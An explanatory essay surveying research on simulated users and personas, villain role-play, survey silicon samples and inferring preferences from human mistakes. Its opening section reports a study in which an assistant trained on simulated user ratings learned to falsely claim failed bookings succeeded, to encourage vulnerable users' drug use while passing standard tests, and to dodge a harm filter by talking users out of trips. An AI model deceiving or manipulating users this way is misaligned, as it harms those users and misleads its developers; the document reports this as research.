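An assistant can also learn to take advantage of its simulated users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter assistant to get the equivalent of a thumbs-up from simulated users. In one setting, the assistant tried to book a trip and the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when the assistant admitted it, so the assistant learned to say the booking had succeeded. In another, users talked about a harmful temptation, such as drug use, and rewarded encouragement. The assistant gave sensible advice at first but learned to encourage them within a few rounds of training.

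Unlike a polite role-player, who is too well behaved, these users have a realistic human weakness. The assistant learns to exploit it because the users also supply the reward.

The weakness doesn't have to be common. In the second setting, the researchers made only 2% of users easy to influence and had the rest reward good advice. The assistant learned to tell them apart from their descriptions, encouraged the vulnerable users and treated the others properly. The reason is visible in the average reward. If a share $e$ of users is vulnerable, and the assistant can recognize them, it is

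$$e\,r_v(\pi_v) + (1-e)\,r_o(\pi_o)$$

where $\pi_v$ is how the assistant treats vulnerable users, $\pi_o$ is how it treats others, and $r_v$ and $r_o$ are the ratings it gets from each. The assistant can maximize the two terms separately, so the best $\pi_v$ is the same whether $e$ is 2% or 50%. A smaller share only weakens the pressure to learn it. This differs from testing, where leaving out a small group causes a correspondingly small error in the overall failure rate.

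A developer might not notice the change. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained assistant scored about the same as the original on standard tests of toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data did little to prevent the harmful behavior, even when they made up as much as three quarters of the data.

It is uncertain how far this applies to real people. Williams and colleagues did not test on real users, partly for ethical reasons, and they describe one of their settings as unrealistic. They argue that the results matter as long as a small minority of users gives this kind of feedback. If the simulation left such people out, the assistant would not learn to exploit them there, but it could still learn to do so later if the developer trained it on real users' ratings.

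A developer can keep vulnerable users as conversation partners and have someone else rate the conversations. Williams and colleagues tried a partial version of this. Users still gave the ratings, but another language model removed harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced the harm. But in the booking setting, the assistant stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather.

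## Can synthetic personas stand in for people who behave badly?

Social scientists use simulated people to learn about real ones, often without testing or training an assistant or vehicle. A researcher describes a synthetic persona, such as a 43-year-old man who is slightly liberal and doesn't attend church, and asks a language model how that person would answer a survey question. Repeating this with thousands of descriptions produces a simulated survey, or "silicon sample".

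A persona's description may be a few demographic labels, an invented life story or a real person's past posts. Researchers have personas answer polls, take part in psychology experiments, argue on simulated social networks that test moderation rules, and react to security risks in unreleased products. Much of what they want to study is misbehavior, such as prejudice, free riding, abuse and carelessness with passwords.

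### Playing villains

Fiction offers a direct test because the model has precise information about how bad the character should be. *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) sorted 800 fictional characters into four equal groups: moral paragons like Jean Valjean; flawed but good characters; egoists, who put themselves first without necessarily wishing anyone harm; and villains like Joffrey Baratheon.

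Language models acted out scenes as these characters. Another model listed every departure from the character's personality and gave each one 1 to 5 penalty points. The score was

$$S = 5 - 0.5D - 0.1D_m + 0.15T$$

where $D$ is the total penalty, $D_m$ is the largest single penalty, and $T$ is the number of times the character spoke. The averages were:

| Character | Score |
|---|---|
| Moral paragon | 3.21 |
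| Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| Egoist | 2.71 |
| Villain | 2.62 |

Most of the drop comes between flawed characters and egoists, so the models have trouble with ordinary selfishness, which is far more common in real populations than villainy. A shortage of examples in fiction doesn't explain it. In the full collection from which the team drew the test, egoists made up 27.5% of the portrayals and paragons 23.6%. (Villains made up only 2.6%.)

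Hypocrisy (3.55), deceit (3.54) and selfishness (3.52) had some of the highest average penalties among villains' traits. Yi and colleagues conclude that models struggle most with traits that contradict their safety training. But villains described as loyal averaged 3.74, compared with 3.33 for cruel ones. Each character has several traits, so a trait's average also reflects the traits that tend to accompany it.

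Yi and colleagues found that models often replace manipulation with open aggression. In one scene, two scheming rulers try to outwit each other. GLM-4.6 wrote a wary exchange of smiles and provocations, while Claude Opus 4.1 had the rulers insult and shove each other. A researcher who used such personas to study fraud would get characters who are openly hostile instead of deceptive.

A model's general ability didn't predict how well it played villains. GLM-4.6 ranked first of 18 models at playing villains but tenth on Arena, a leaderboard for general conversation. The rank correlation between the two lists, calculated from the published scores, is about −0.02. Yi and colleagues also argue that the models with the most safety training do worst, citing the low ranks of the Claude models. But they didn't measure how much safety training each model had, and the model that ranked last was Qwen3-Max,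 not a Claude model.

### Is safety training to blame?

Jun, Choi and colleagues tested the cause more directly in *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (2026). They first confirmed that five models played immoral characters worse than moral ones, then rewrote the characters to reverse their morality. In group scenes, making a moral character immoral cut Qwen3-235B's score by 22.2 points, but making an immoral character moral raised it by only 3.5.

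A rewritten character may be less coherent than an original, which would lower its score whether it was made moral or immoral. If that drop is the same in both cases, it is about 9 points, and immorality itself lowers the score by about 13. For DeepSeek-v3.2, the same calculation gives 9 and 11. The gaps between the original moral and immoral characters were 8.4 and 9.2 points, so immorality alone could account for them.

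Jun and colleagues also compared a model before and after preference training, the stage in which it learns to produce the answers that raters prefer:

| | Moral, before | Moral, after | Immoral, before | Immoral, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness to the character | 15.9 | 16.7 | 13.4 | 7.0 |
| Average of three measures | 19.7 | 25.4 | 15.4 | 17.8 |

Preference training nearly halved faithfulness to immoral characters, though their average score still rose because the stories around them improved. The drop in faithfulness is the best evidence that training for approval suppresses bad conduct, but it comes from one model. The overall gap between moral and immoral characters was already 4.3 points before preference training, so preference training isn't the whole cause. The model had already gone through instruction tuning, which may have had a similar effect.

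A second explanation is that the model keeps slipping back into its usual character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models play up to 275 roles and recorded their internal activity. The axis along which the roles differed most had consultants and reviewers at one end and bards, ghosts and tricksters at the other. The models' default assistant character was close to the consultants' end. When the team repeated the analysis with personality traits, calm, methodical and conscientious were at one end and flippant, mercurial and bitter were at the other. A bitter customer is therefore far from the model's default character.

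Lu and colleagues then changed the models' internal activity to push them toward the assistant end while they played roles designed to draw out harmful answers. The models gave far fewer harmful answers, but they seldom refused and usually gave a harmless answer instead. For instance, when Llama 3.3 was playing an eco-extremist who promotes violence and was asked how to disrupt harmful businesses, the push changed its suggestions from vandalism and cyberattacks to boycotts. A researcher would notice a refusal, but could easily record the boycotts as an extremist's real opinion.

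This experiment shows that a shift toward the assistant character can sanitize a persona, but it is an inference that the same shift spoils ordinary surveys. Without the push, the models gave harmful answers in 65% to 89% of these role-plays, so they can leave the assistant character quite easily when prompted to. They were more likely to keep it in mild roles. For example, when the researchers told Qwen 3 that it was an economist and asked where it came from, it replied that a lab at Alibaba had developed it.

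### Socially approved answers

People tend to give survey interviewers answers that make them look good. In *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025) tested whether personas do this more than people. They simulated 5,441 respondents to a 2020 US election survey, drawing each one's race, age, gender, politics and other attributes from the survey's figures. The questions covered topics such as refugees, gay marriage and help with health insurance.

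The main measure is the desirability gap. For some questions, it is the share of personas who chose the socially approved answer minus the share of people who did. For rating scales, it is the difference between the average ratings of personas and people, divided by the length of the scale. The average gap was 0.22 for a small Llama model, 0.12 for a larger one and 0.19 for GPT-4.1-mini. If half of real respondents favored more spending on health insurance, a gap of 0.19 would mean that 69% of personas did.

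Some of this may be political bias, because whenever a question had an approved answer, it was also the more left-wing one. Two questions divided left and right only weakly, which makes them a better test of this explanation, though two are too few to settle it. GPT-4.1-mini's gap was 0.30 on drug addiction but −0.05 on gender roles, so on gender roles the personas were slightly less likely than people to give the approved answer.

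Chapala and colleagues tried four remedies, mostly borrowed from research on human respondents:

- They reworded questions neutrally and asked what "this respondent" would think.
- They reversed the meaning of the question.
- They told the model to value logic and objectivity.
- They promised that nobody would judge the answers and asked for sincerity.

The promise increased the average size of GPT-4.1-mini's gap from 0.20 to 0.26. Telling the model to be logical also made it worse, and reversing the questions had inconsistent effects. Rewording helped the small Llama model and GPT-4.1-mini but not the larger Llama. The third-person question was the most reliable part of the rewording. Used alone, it reduced the average size of the gap from 0.31 to 0.25 for the small Llama model and from 0.20 to 0.16 for GPT-4.1-mini. Perhaps a model predicting a stranger's answer is less likely to give its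 own, but the study didn't test why the change worked.

Even a perfect remedy would only make the personas match what people told the survey, so if real respondents hid their prejudices from the interviewer, those prejudices would be missing from the personas' answers too. The personas also substantially reproduced the differences between groups of real respondents for only two of the eight attributes in each description, ideology and party. A researcher who wants to know how unpopular opinions vary with age or churchgoing would learn little from them.

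### People who shred everything

In computer security, much human misbehavior is carelessness. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes*, built 30 tests from 15 studies of real people and ran them on 12 models. Each model's average score fell between 50 and 64 out of 100, and larger models often scored lower than smaller ones. For example, GPT-4.1 scored 50, while GPT-4.1-mini scored 61.

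The personas often behaved more responsibly than people do. They were asked whether they shred or burn personal documents when disposing of them. When the description included beliefs and habits tailored to the test, 754 of 759 personas gave the highest answer on a five-point scale. With a more general description of the person's attitude to privacy, 461 did, and 125 mentioned practical obstacles such as not owning a shredder. In another test, real people had revealed more sensitive information when they had explicit control over its publication, but some groups of personas became more guarded.

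Although the tailored descriptions produced such uniform answers about shredding, they did better in experiments on behavior. One experiment tested whether people give real information more readily when a website links to its privacy policy. Personas with general privacy attitudes gave false information almost every time, with or without the link. When personas had tailored descriptions, all 100 gave false information without the link, but only 21 did with it.

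The scores for these experiments need care. Let $r$ be the rate of a behavior in one condition divided by its rate in the other, arranged so that the human result is above 1. When $r$ is between 1 and 100, the score is

$$50 + 50\,\frac{\ln r}{\ln 100}$$

Personas that ignore the experiment completely have $r = 1$ and score 50. Personas built from demographic labels averaged 56 on behavior tests. Because the formula doesn't include the size of the human effect, a stronger reaction always scores higher, even if it is far stronger than people's. A score of 95 requires one condition to produce the behavior 63 times as often as the other. The scores above 95 that Li and colleagues report for some behavior tests could therefore reflect exaggerated reactions.

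They also tried telling the personas to weigh risks against convenience with limited attention, as psychological theories say people do. This raised the overall score by an average of 2.6 points across four models. In an experiment on admitting to sensitive behavior, the personas sounded more human but did not become less cautious. The number whose reasoning mentioned a "benefit" rose from 13 to 61 in 100, while the number who withheld the information also rose, from 79 to 90.

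The same instruction lowered the average score on attitude surveys. Personas that had rated their motivation to protect their accounts 5 out of 5 now rated it 3. Real people tend to claim high ideals and then act carelessly, so a persona must reproduce both the ideals and the carelessness to match them on surveys and behavior tests.

### The right average from the wrong people

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with people in a large cooperation game. In each round, every player chose either to cooperate with all their neighbors in a network or to defect against all of them. Two cooperating neighbors earned 7 points each. A defector earned 10 from a cooperating neighbor, who got nothing, and two defectors got nothing from each other.

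Nine models produced very different levels of cooperation, and the team chose Llama 4 for the main analysis because it came closest to the human average. Cooperation among the simulated players fell in the early rounds and then leveled off, as it did among people. On a regular grid, the simulated players cooperated less often than people on average (29.1% of the time versus 36.8%).

The simulated players were too similar to one another. The standard deviation of individual cooperation rates was 17 percentage points among people but 7 among simulated players. If both distributions were bell curves, about 6% of people would cooperate less than a tenth of the time, compared with 0.3% of simulated players. A researcher using simulated players to test a penalty for persistent free riders would have almost nobody to penalize, and the most generous players would be missing too.

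In a second network, where players had between 2 and 16 neighbors, the simulated spread was 15 points, close to the human spread of 16. Some of that variety may come from the players' different positions in the network rather than differences in character. When the team reshuffled the connections every round, the simulated spread fell to 9 points, while the human spread was 21.

On the grid, simulated players who had just defected also responded to their neighbors' behavior in the opposite direction from humans when choosing whether to cooperate. Replacing 20% of the players with ones that chose at random brought some measures closer to the human data but didn't correct these responses. Random players would also be little use for testing a penalty, because they defect half the time whatever the penalty is.

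Two of the nine models were versions that other developers had altered to weaken their refusals. They behaved differently from the originals, but neither was the closest match to people, so removing safety training doesn't automatically restore human behavior.

### Personas that are too bad

Simulated people can also behave worse than real ones. Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, built personas of 1,186 X users and had them reply to the same posts about the 2024 US election that those users had answered. Some personas were based only on the user's political leaning, and others on the user's nickname, biography and a sample of past posts.

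More information made the personas more consistent and more extreme. When DeepSeek had only the users' political leaning, its replies for Republican users took the Republican side about 45% of the time. Adding their past posts raised this to 95%. For politically neutral users, the share of neutral replies fell from 71% to 13%. The fuller personas also used more toxic language and more partisan hashtags, and the models caricatured right-leaning users more than left-leaning ones. A person's old posts show which side they are on, and the model seems to bring that side into every reply.

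Other simulations of online debate err in the opposite direction. *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents* (2025) reports that its agents drifted toward neutral positions and tone, though they produced some toxic content. The direction of the error therefore depends at least partly on the prompt and setting.

A simulation can be too toxic in some places and too mild in others. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) compares a simulated technology forum with Voat, a site similar to Reddit. Average toxicity was fairly close, at 0.143 in the simulation and 0.119 on Voat. But the simulated opening posts were almost four times as toxic as the real ones (0.116 compared with 0.031), while the simulated comments were less toxic than real comments. The builders had given each persona a level of toxicity in its description.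 Lowering those levels to correct the overall average would make the comments even milder.

Group labels distort personas in a different way. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) compared four language models with 3,200 people across 16 identities. The people answered questions either as members of a group or while imitating a group they didn't belong to. On questions about politics and life in the US, the models' answers as non-binary people and people with impaired vision were often closer to outsiders' imitations than to members' own answers. When asked about immigration, for example, GPT-4 playing a person with impaired vision mentioned being unable to see the crowds at the border.

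Wang and colleagues explain that online text rarely identifies its author's group, so a phrase like "a blind person" often appears in writing by people who aren't blind. By the same reasoning, a persona made from a group label may have the faults that outsiders attribute to the group. Replacing the label with a name typical of the group, such as "Darnell Pierre" for "Black man", often brought the persona's answers closer to those of real members, but some difference remained.

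The personas of all four models were also less varied than people. Instruction tuning may be a cause, since all four models had learned to follow instructions, including one whose training data omitted moralizing answers. Wang and colleagues instead attribute the lack of variety to training that rewards the most likely text, which is doubtful because pretraining heavily penalizes a model for ruling out anything that people write. Instruction tuning is at least as likely an explanation. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were especially uniform, and their 100 answers to a question typically covered only three of five possible positions. For these two models, the researchers suggest that the likely reason is alignment, the training that makes a model helpful and safe.

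Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's word choice more random, made GPT-4 incoherent before its answers became as varied in meaning as people's.

### Models that never learned to assist

If assistant training causes much of the trouble, a researcher could use a model that hasn't had any. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, argue that a pretrained model already contains a mixture of personas. They write the probability of a message $u$ in a conversation $c$ as

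$$p(u \mid c) = \int p(u \mid c, z)\, p(z \mid c)\, dz$$

where $z$ stands for the kind of person writing and their state of mind. The model has seen many people's text, and the conversation so far narrows down who might be speaking. If 5% of the people who could have written the earlier messages would now lose their temper, a perfect mixture does so 5% of the time. The researcher provides a sample of someone's conversation for the model to continue, instead of instructing it to play a role.

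Kang and colleagues compared pretrained models with instruction-tuned versions of the same models. On a measure of similarity to human text, where 1 means indistinguishable, the pretrained models scored 0.95 to 0.97 on three sets of conversations, and the tuned versions scored lower. In a travel-planning task, people expressed an average of 0.9 assigned preferences per message, pretrained models 0.9 to 1.2, and tuned models 2.8 to 6.6. One tuned model answered "how are you doing today?" by asking for places with outdoor seating. The pretrained models' advantage was smaller and less consistent for the order of requests and replies in booking conversations, where one tuned model did slightly better than its pretrained version.

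The study didn't measure hostility, deceit or other misbehavior separately. A high similarity score is encouraging, but such scores can easily miss a small group of badly behaved people.

Pretrained models also have practical drawbacks. In long conversations, they wander off topic and lose track of what the person wanted. They can produce harmful text, which is useful for studying moderation but not if real participants will read it. Kang and colleagues also say that pretrained models reproduce many typical human mistakes, but usually less often than people make them, and are bad at playing someone who lacks ordinary knowledge. Another problem is that people's online writing describes their actions without recording them. The team therefore suggests asking a persona what it has just done, because asking what it will do tends to produce good intentions.

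A proposed tandem model is meant to keep conversations on track. A pretrained model writes several possible messages, and an instruction-tuned model chooses one without changing its wording. The tandem scored almost as well as pretrained models on similarity to human text, and its order of requests and replies was the closest to people's.

However, choosing between candidates could bring the sanitizing back. Suppose 5% of the possible messages are hostile and the supervising model picks a polite one whenever it can. With two candidates, a hostile message gets through only if both are hostile, which happens 0.25% of the time. This has the same effect as a strong exponential tilt, even though the model that writes the messages hasn't changed.

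Jun and colleagues keep the instruction-tuned model and change how it chooses its words, amplifying the parts of a character's description that it tends to suppress. They report a much smaller performance gap between moral and immoral characters, with no loss for the moral ones. In a study of real people, though, the amplification would have to be no stronger than needed, or it could produce caricatures like those Nudo and colleagues found.

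Kang and colleagues are also exploring how the supervising model could make personas less knowledgeable. It would estimate how likely a person with a given background is to know a fact, and let the persona use the fact with that probability. A builder could treat hostility the same way, much as NeuralNDE lets through a set share of crashes. But the builder would need to know how often real people turn hostile in a given situation, and a language model's estimate may be biased by the same training that made the personas too polite.

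## Why does learning what people want require a model of their mistakes?

Some systems try to work out what people want from the choices they make, which is called reward inference, or inverse reinforcement learning. A grocery app, for example, may use a customer's past purchases to infer what she likes, so that it can order for her. Copying her past orders would be easier, but a program that knows her preferences can also choose for her in a shop she has never visited, or choose better than she does. Another advantage, cited in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that a reward function often describes behavior much more briefly than a list of what to do in every situation.

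To work backward from choices, the program needs a model of how people choose. The most common one is the Boltzmann rule, which gives option $a$ the probability

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta U(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta U(b)}}$$

Here $U(a)$ is how much the person values the option, and $\beta$ is their choice sensitivity. At $\beta = 0$ they choose at random, and as $\beta$ grows they take the best option more and more reliably. With two options, the rule can be turned around to give the preference:

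$$U(a) - U(b) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{P(a)}{P(b)}$$

### One snack, two explanations

Suppose an office worker takes chips instead of an apple 70% of the time. If $\beta = 1$, she prefers chips by $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85.

Now suppose that chips within reach tempt her, and that the temptation adds 1.5 to their pull without making her value them more. Then $0.85 = U(\text{chips}) - U(\text{apple}) + 1.5$, so she prefers the apple by about 0.65. Both models predict that she takes the chips 70% of the time, so a simulation of the office kitchen would work equally well with either. But a program that stocks the kitchen should buy more chips under the first model and fewer under the second.

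The Boltzmann rule allows for mistakes, but only random ones. A person who follows it picks the worse of two options less than half the time, so it can't describe a mistake that someone usually makes. Assuming that people choose this way is therefore a form of sanitizing. The program's model still reflects how often the person eats chips, but it records their weakness of will as a taste for chips.

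*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) still applies a version of the rule to demonstrations that people give a robot, with separate sensitivity settings for the initial demonstrations and for later, targeted ones. RLHF also treats choices as evidence of what people value, so careless annotators can distort its results.

### Donuts and detours

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) built temptation into their model of how people choose. Their example is someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A program could predict this person's behavior well and still be wrong about what they value.

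Their model uses hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward $d$ days away by $1 + kd$. With $k = 1$, a person takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, because tomorrow's money feels like $55. But the same person prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because the two rewards feel like about $3.44 and $3.23 now. When the 30th day arrives, they will change their mind and take the $100.

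The researchers tested their model on an invented character who goes out to eat three times. He chooses a donut store twice and a vegetarian cafe once, and he takes a long detour to the cafe that avoids the donut store. A model that leaves out temptation infers that he prefers donuts and treats the cafe visit as noise. The researchers' model, which includes temptation, gives a probability of 0.59 that he prefers the cafe, because the detour makes sense for someone who expects to give in if he walks past the donut store.

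Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% also thought he preferred the cafe. With so few judges, this is indistinguishable from an even split, though counting visits would have favored donuts two to one. Because the character doesn't exist, agreement between the model and the judges can't show that either is right. In another experiment, some people thought he made the detour because he had been heading for a noodle shop and falsely believed it was open.

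### Any preference can explain any behavior

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that there is no limit to this ambiguity. They divide a person into a reward function $R$, which is what she wants, and a planner $p$, which turns wants into actions and contains all her biases. An explanation fits if $p(R) = \pi$, where $\pi$ is her behavior in every possible situation. Any $R$ can be made to fit, because the planner can ignore it and produce $\pi$ regardless. Three explanations are always available:

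- She wants nothing and acts by reflex.
- She wants exactly what she does at each moment, and always succeeds.
- She wants the opposite of what she does, and always fails.

More data can't rule these out, since $\pi$ already covers every situation. Having the office worker order her snack a day ahead, out of reach of the chips, wouldn't settle the matter either. If ordering ahead removes the temptation, one snack model predicts that she orders chips 70% of the time and the other predicts 34%. But an order for the apple reveals her real preference only if we assume that people choose better in advance. Perhaps she enjoys chips more, and every evening she overestimates how much she will like the next day's apple.

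When several explanations fit the same behavior, scientists usually prefer the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Any explanation must contain enough information to generate the behavior, and the three above contain little else, so they are about as short as an explanation can be. A sensible account of a person would also have to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies, which probably makes it longer. This part of the argument is informal because nobody has a formal definition of "sensible".

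A second result doesn't depend on that argument. Negating both the planner and the reward in the correct explanation produces another explanation that predicts the same behavior and is almost as short, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite. A system that acts on the wrong explanation can do great harm. Every reward function fits the data, and whatever the system does, its behavior falls short under some reward function by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

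Examining a person's reasoning as well as their actions might help an observer infer what they want. In one of the paper's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and decides to call. She may want his money and think her cards are better, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and have concluded from his confidence that his cards are better. Her action is the same in both cases, but her calculations would be different. To infer her aim from them, an observer would have to know what each part of the calculation refers to, which is hard when it takes place in a brain.

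### What has to be assumed

An obvious objection is that nobody would believe the three explanations. People judge one another's wants and mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions that they can't get from observation or from a preference for simple explanations. They call these "normative assumptions" and hope that a few will be enough.

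Existing methods for learning what people want already make assumptions about their mistakes. *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2025) compares several methods by what they imply about error, the gap between what a person chooses and what they would choose after careful thought. Economists who infer preferences directly from choices assume there is no error. A policymaker who nudges everyone toward saving more assumes that most people err in the same direction. A typical recommender system assumes that errors average out among similar people. The office worker with the 1.5 temptation is a counterexample to the first and third assumptions, and a colleague who really does like chips is a counterexample to the second.

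*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops a different assumption, that a person's way of choosing stays fixed, and studies people who are still learning. This approach suits beginners' mistakes, which fade with practice, better than it suits a lasting temptation.

A program could also learn the biases from data. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this with simulated people walking through small mazes toward rewards. Some walkers were shortsighted, overconfident or easily tempted. A neural network learned how the walkers planned while the program inferred what they wanted. To avoid the impossibility result, the researchers assumed that each walker plans the same way in every maze. They also either assumed that the walkers were close to rational or gave the program the true rewards in some mazes.

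Each method's score was the share of the available reward that a perfect planner would collect if it pursued the inferred preferences. Averaged over 12 kinds of walker, the score was 67% under the assumption of perfect choice and 80% under the Boltzmann rule. Learning the biases raised it to 86% with the near-rational assumption and 90% with known rewards. But the network was an imprecise planner. For an unbiased walker, replacing it with an exact formula raised the score from about 87% to 98%, so imprecision lowered the score by about as much as learning the biases had raised it over the Boltzmann rule.

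The appendix contains a more striking result. The researchers removed the near-rational assumption by starting the network untrained, instead of first training it to imitate a rational walker. For the unbiased walker, the results were:

| Network at the start | Moves predicted correctly in new mazes | Share of possible reward |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on a rational walker | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| Untrained | 72.4% | 2.6% |

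The untrained network predicted behavior better but learned essentially nothing about what the walker wanted. Without an assumption to separate the planner from the reward, training can divide the behavior between them in any way that predicts well. A developer who chose between these versions by predictive accuracy would pick the one that is useless for learning what the walker wanted.

### Mistakes as evidence

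Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that mistakes can reveal more about a person than perfect choices do, if the program models them correctly. In the snack example, someone who always takes her favorite snack reveals which one it is, but not how much she prefers it. Someone who follows the Boltzmann rule and takes it 70% of the time reveals both.

In the researchers' driving example, a simulated driver has to merge, and a program tries to infer how much the driver cares about speed and other goals. A driver who plans well ahead merges between two cars whatever those preferences are. A shortsighted driver who cares enough about speed leaves the road to overtake. With four possible sets of preferences, the program could gain at most $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ units of information. It gained 0.70 from the most shortsighted driver and 0.004 from the one who planned furthest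 ahead. If someone had removed the misbehavior from the data, the program would have lost its best evidence of what the driver wanted.

The benefit depends on the right model. When the program treated biased people as Boltzmann choosers, its conclusions were sometimes worse than if it had ignored their behavior and kept its initial guess. For example, a shortsighted person may take a small reward because they can't see a larger one further away, and the program concludes that they value the two about equally. In many cases, modeling the right type of bias was enough, even if the program got its strength wrong.

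The mathematical analysis in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) is less encouraging. It suggests that very mild errors in the choice model can lead to very large errors in the inferred preferences. The findings are compatible because Skalse and Abate describe what can go wrong, while Chan and colleagues describe what often happened in a few small simulations. Those simulations used artificial people because nobody can look up a real person's true preferences to check the inferred ones.

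Some mistakes are also harder to detect than others. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, simulated 1,000 drivers with different tendencies to overlook traffic cones, ice and parked cars, then tried to recover those tendencies from their driving. They recovered the tendency to overlook cones better than the tendency to overlook parked cars. Hitting a parked car is bad enough that even a driver inclined to overlook one usually pays attention, so the tendency rarely shows. This is a problem for safety research, where rare lapses with serious consequences matter most.

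### Testing instead of watching

Suppose an assistant's advice works 75% of the time, but its user fails to notice a fifth of the successes. The user experiences a 60% success rate and behaves exactly like an attentive user whose advice works 60% of the time. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that no amount of watching can distinguish the two users if the observer sees only their actions and not the outcomes, even if the observer already knows how they learn and choose.

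They then let the observer interfere by making an option fail repeatedly. An unbiased person gives up on the option, while a person with strong confirmation bias keeps choosing it because they explain away failures of anything they already trust. In simulation, 16 to 27 rounds were enough to tell the two apart reliably.

The two results concern different biases, so the second doesn't solve the problem raised by the first. Forced failures don't expose a user who overlooks successes, because that user sees failures as clearly as anyone. The researchers leave open whether observation alone could reveal confirmation bias. They haven't tested the method on people, and they warn that 16 failures in a row would drive real users away and that developers shouldn't fabricate outcomes at all. Still, the result is a reason to ask or test people instead of collecting more logs.

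### Reproducing an error and recognizing it

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg et al., 2023) describes software that learns to read X-rays from radiologists' diagnoses. Some research suggests that radiologists make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning. A model that predicts their diagnoses perfectly has no faults by the standard of distributional fidelity, but it will reproduce those errors, and its output won't distinguish tired guesses from expert judgments. A hospital that wanted the radiologists' expertise without these errors would have to know which diagnoses to discount. According to Kleinberg et al., developers typically don't record how long the radiologist had been working.

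Kleinberg et al. report an audit in which Facebook's feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower, although users said they valued those posts equally. Facebook's friend suggestions, which people consider more carefully, didn't show the pattern, and in a laboratory experiment time pressure seemed to increase the bias. This suggests that the feed had learned from quick, automatic clicks and treated them as preferences, though users may have said they valued the posts equally to look good. Kleinberg et al. recommend comparing hasty behavior with deliberate behavior and surveying a small sample of users, which would give a program some evidence about which clicks reflect what users want.

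Christiano's *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* describes the difficulty as separating the "good" part of human decisions from the "bad" part. Some of this is easy when there is a written norm. A program can check a simulated driver against the traffic code and flag every red light it runs, whatever the reason. But the traffic code can't show whether the driver made a mistake by their own standards. A simulator can match recordings of real drivers perfectly without distinguishing those who missed the signal from those who were in a hurry. A system meant to help drivers has to make that distinction, because a warning about the signal is useful only to someone who missed it.

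## When is it right to leave misbehavior out, and how is it contained when it stays in?

The case for leaving misbehavior out is strongest when a program acts for people, because there is little reason for it to copy their mistakes. A passenger gains nothing if a self-driving car misses red lights as often as a human driver does, and someone who asks an assistant a medical question wants the right answer rather than the most common one.

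### Assistants that repeat misconceptions

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief. An imitative falsehood, in the paper's terms, is a false answer that a model's training text makes likely. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3 answered that you get seven years of bad luck, while the smallest answered only, "You smash a mirror."

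The best model was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person who could look things up. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones in the same family. We would expect this if the falsehoods come from imitation, because a larger model predicts human writing better, including the misconceptions in it.

The 58% isn't a typical success rate, though. Lin and colleagues produced 437 of the questions by testing candidates on GPT-3 and dropping those it consistently answered correctly. This makes the test harder than one made of ordinary questions, and it may have selected some questions that confused the model for other reasons, such as unusual wording.

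Developers have since added a lot of training beyond imitation, and current models come close to the human score on a two-choice version of the test released in 2025. But Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, found that a simple classifier could identify the true answers in that version with 68.9% accuracy without seeing the questions. It used six features of the answers, such as their length, but relied mostly on the number of negative words, since the true answer to a question about a misconception is often some form of "no". The team removed the pairs with the strongest cues and released the remaining 476 of 790, on which the classifier does barely better than chance. High scores on the 2025 version are therefore weaker evidence of truthfulness than they seem, although counting negative words can't explain a score near the human level.

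A synthetic persona in a survey about health beliefs should sometimes say that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, because some real respondents would. An assistant should be able to recognize that people believe this without saying it's true. A self-driving car has to predict that other drivers may run red lights, but it shouldn't run them itself. So developers can stop a program from misbehaving without removing everything it has learned about misbehavior.

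### A car that rolled through stop signs

In October 2020, Tesla gave some drivers who were testing its Full Self-Driving software a "rolling stop" option, which let the car pass through an all-way stop without stopping, as many people do. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), the car did this only if the driver had turned the option on and the car was moving at less than 5.6 mph. Visibility also had to be good, every road into the intersection had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less, and the car had to have detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby.

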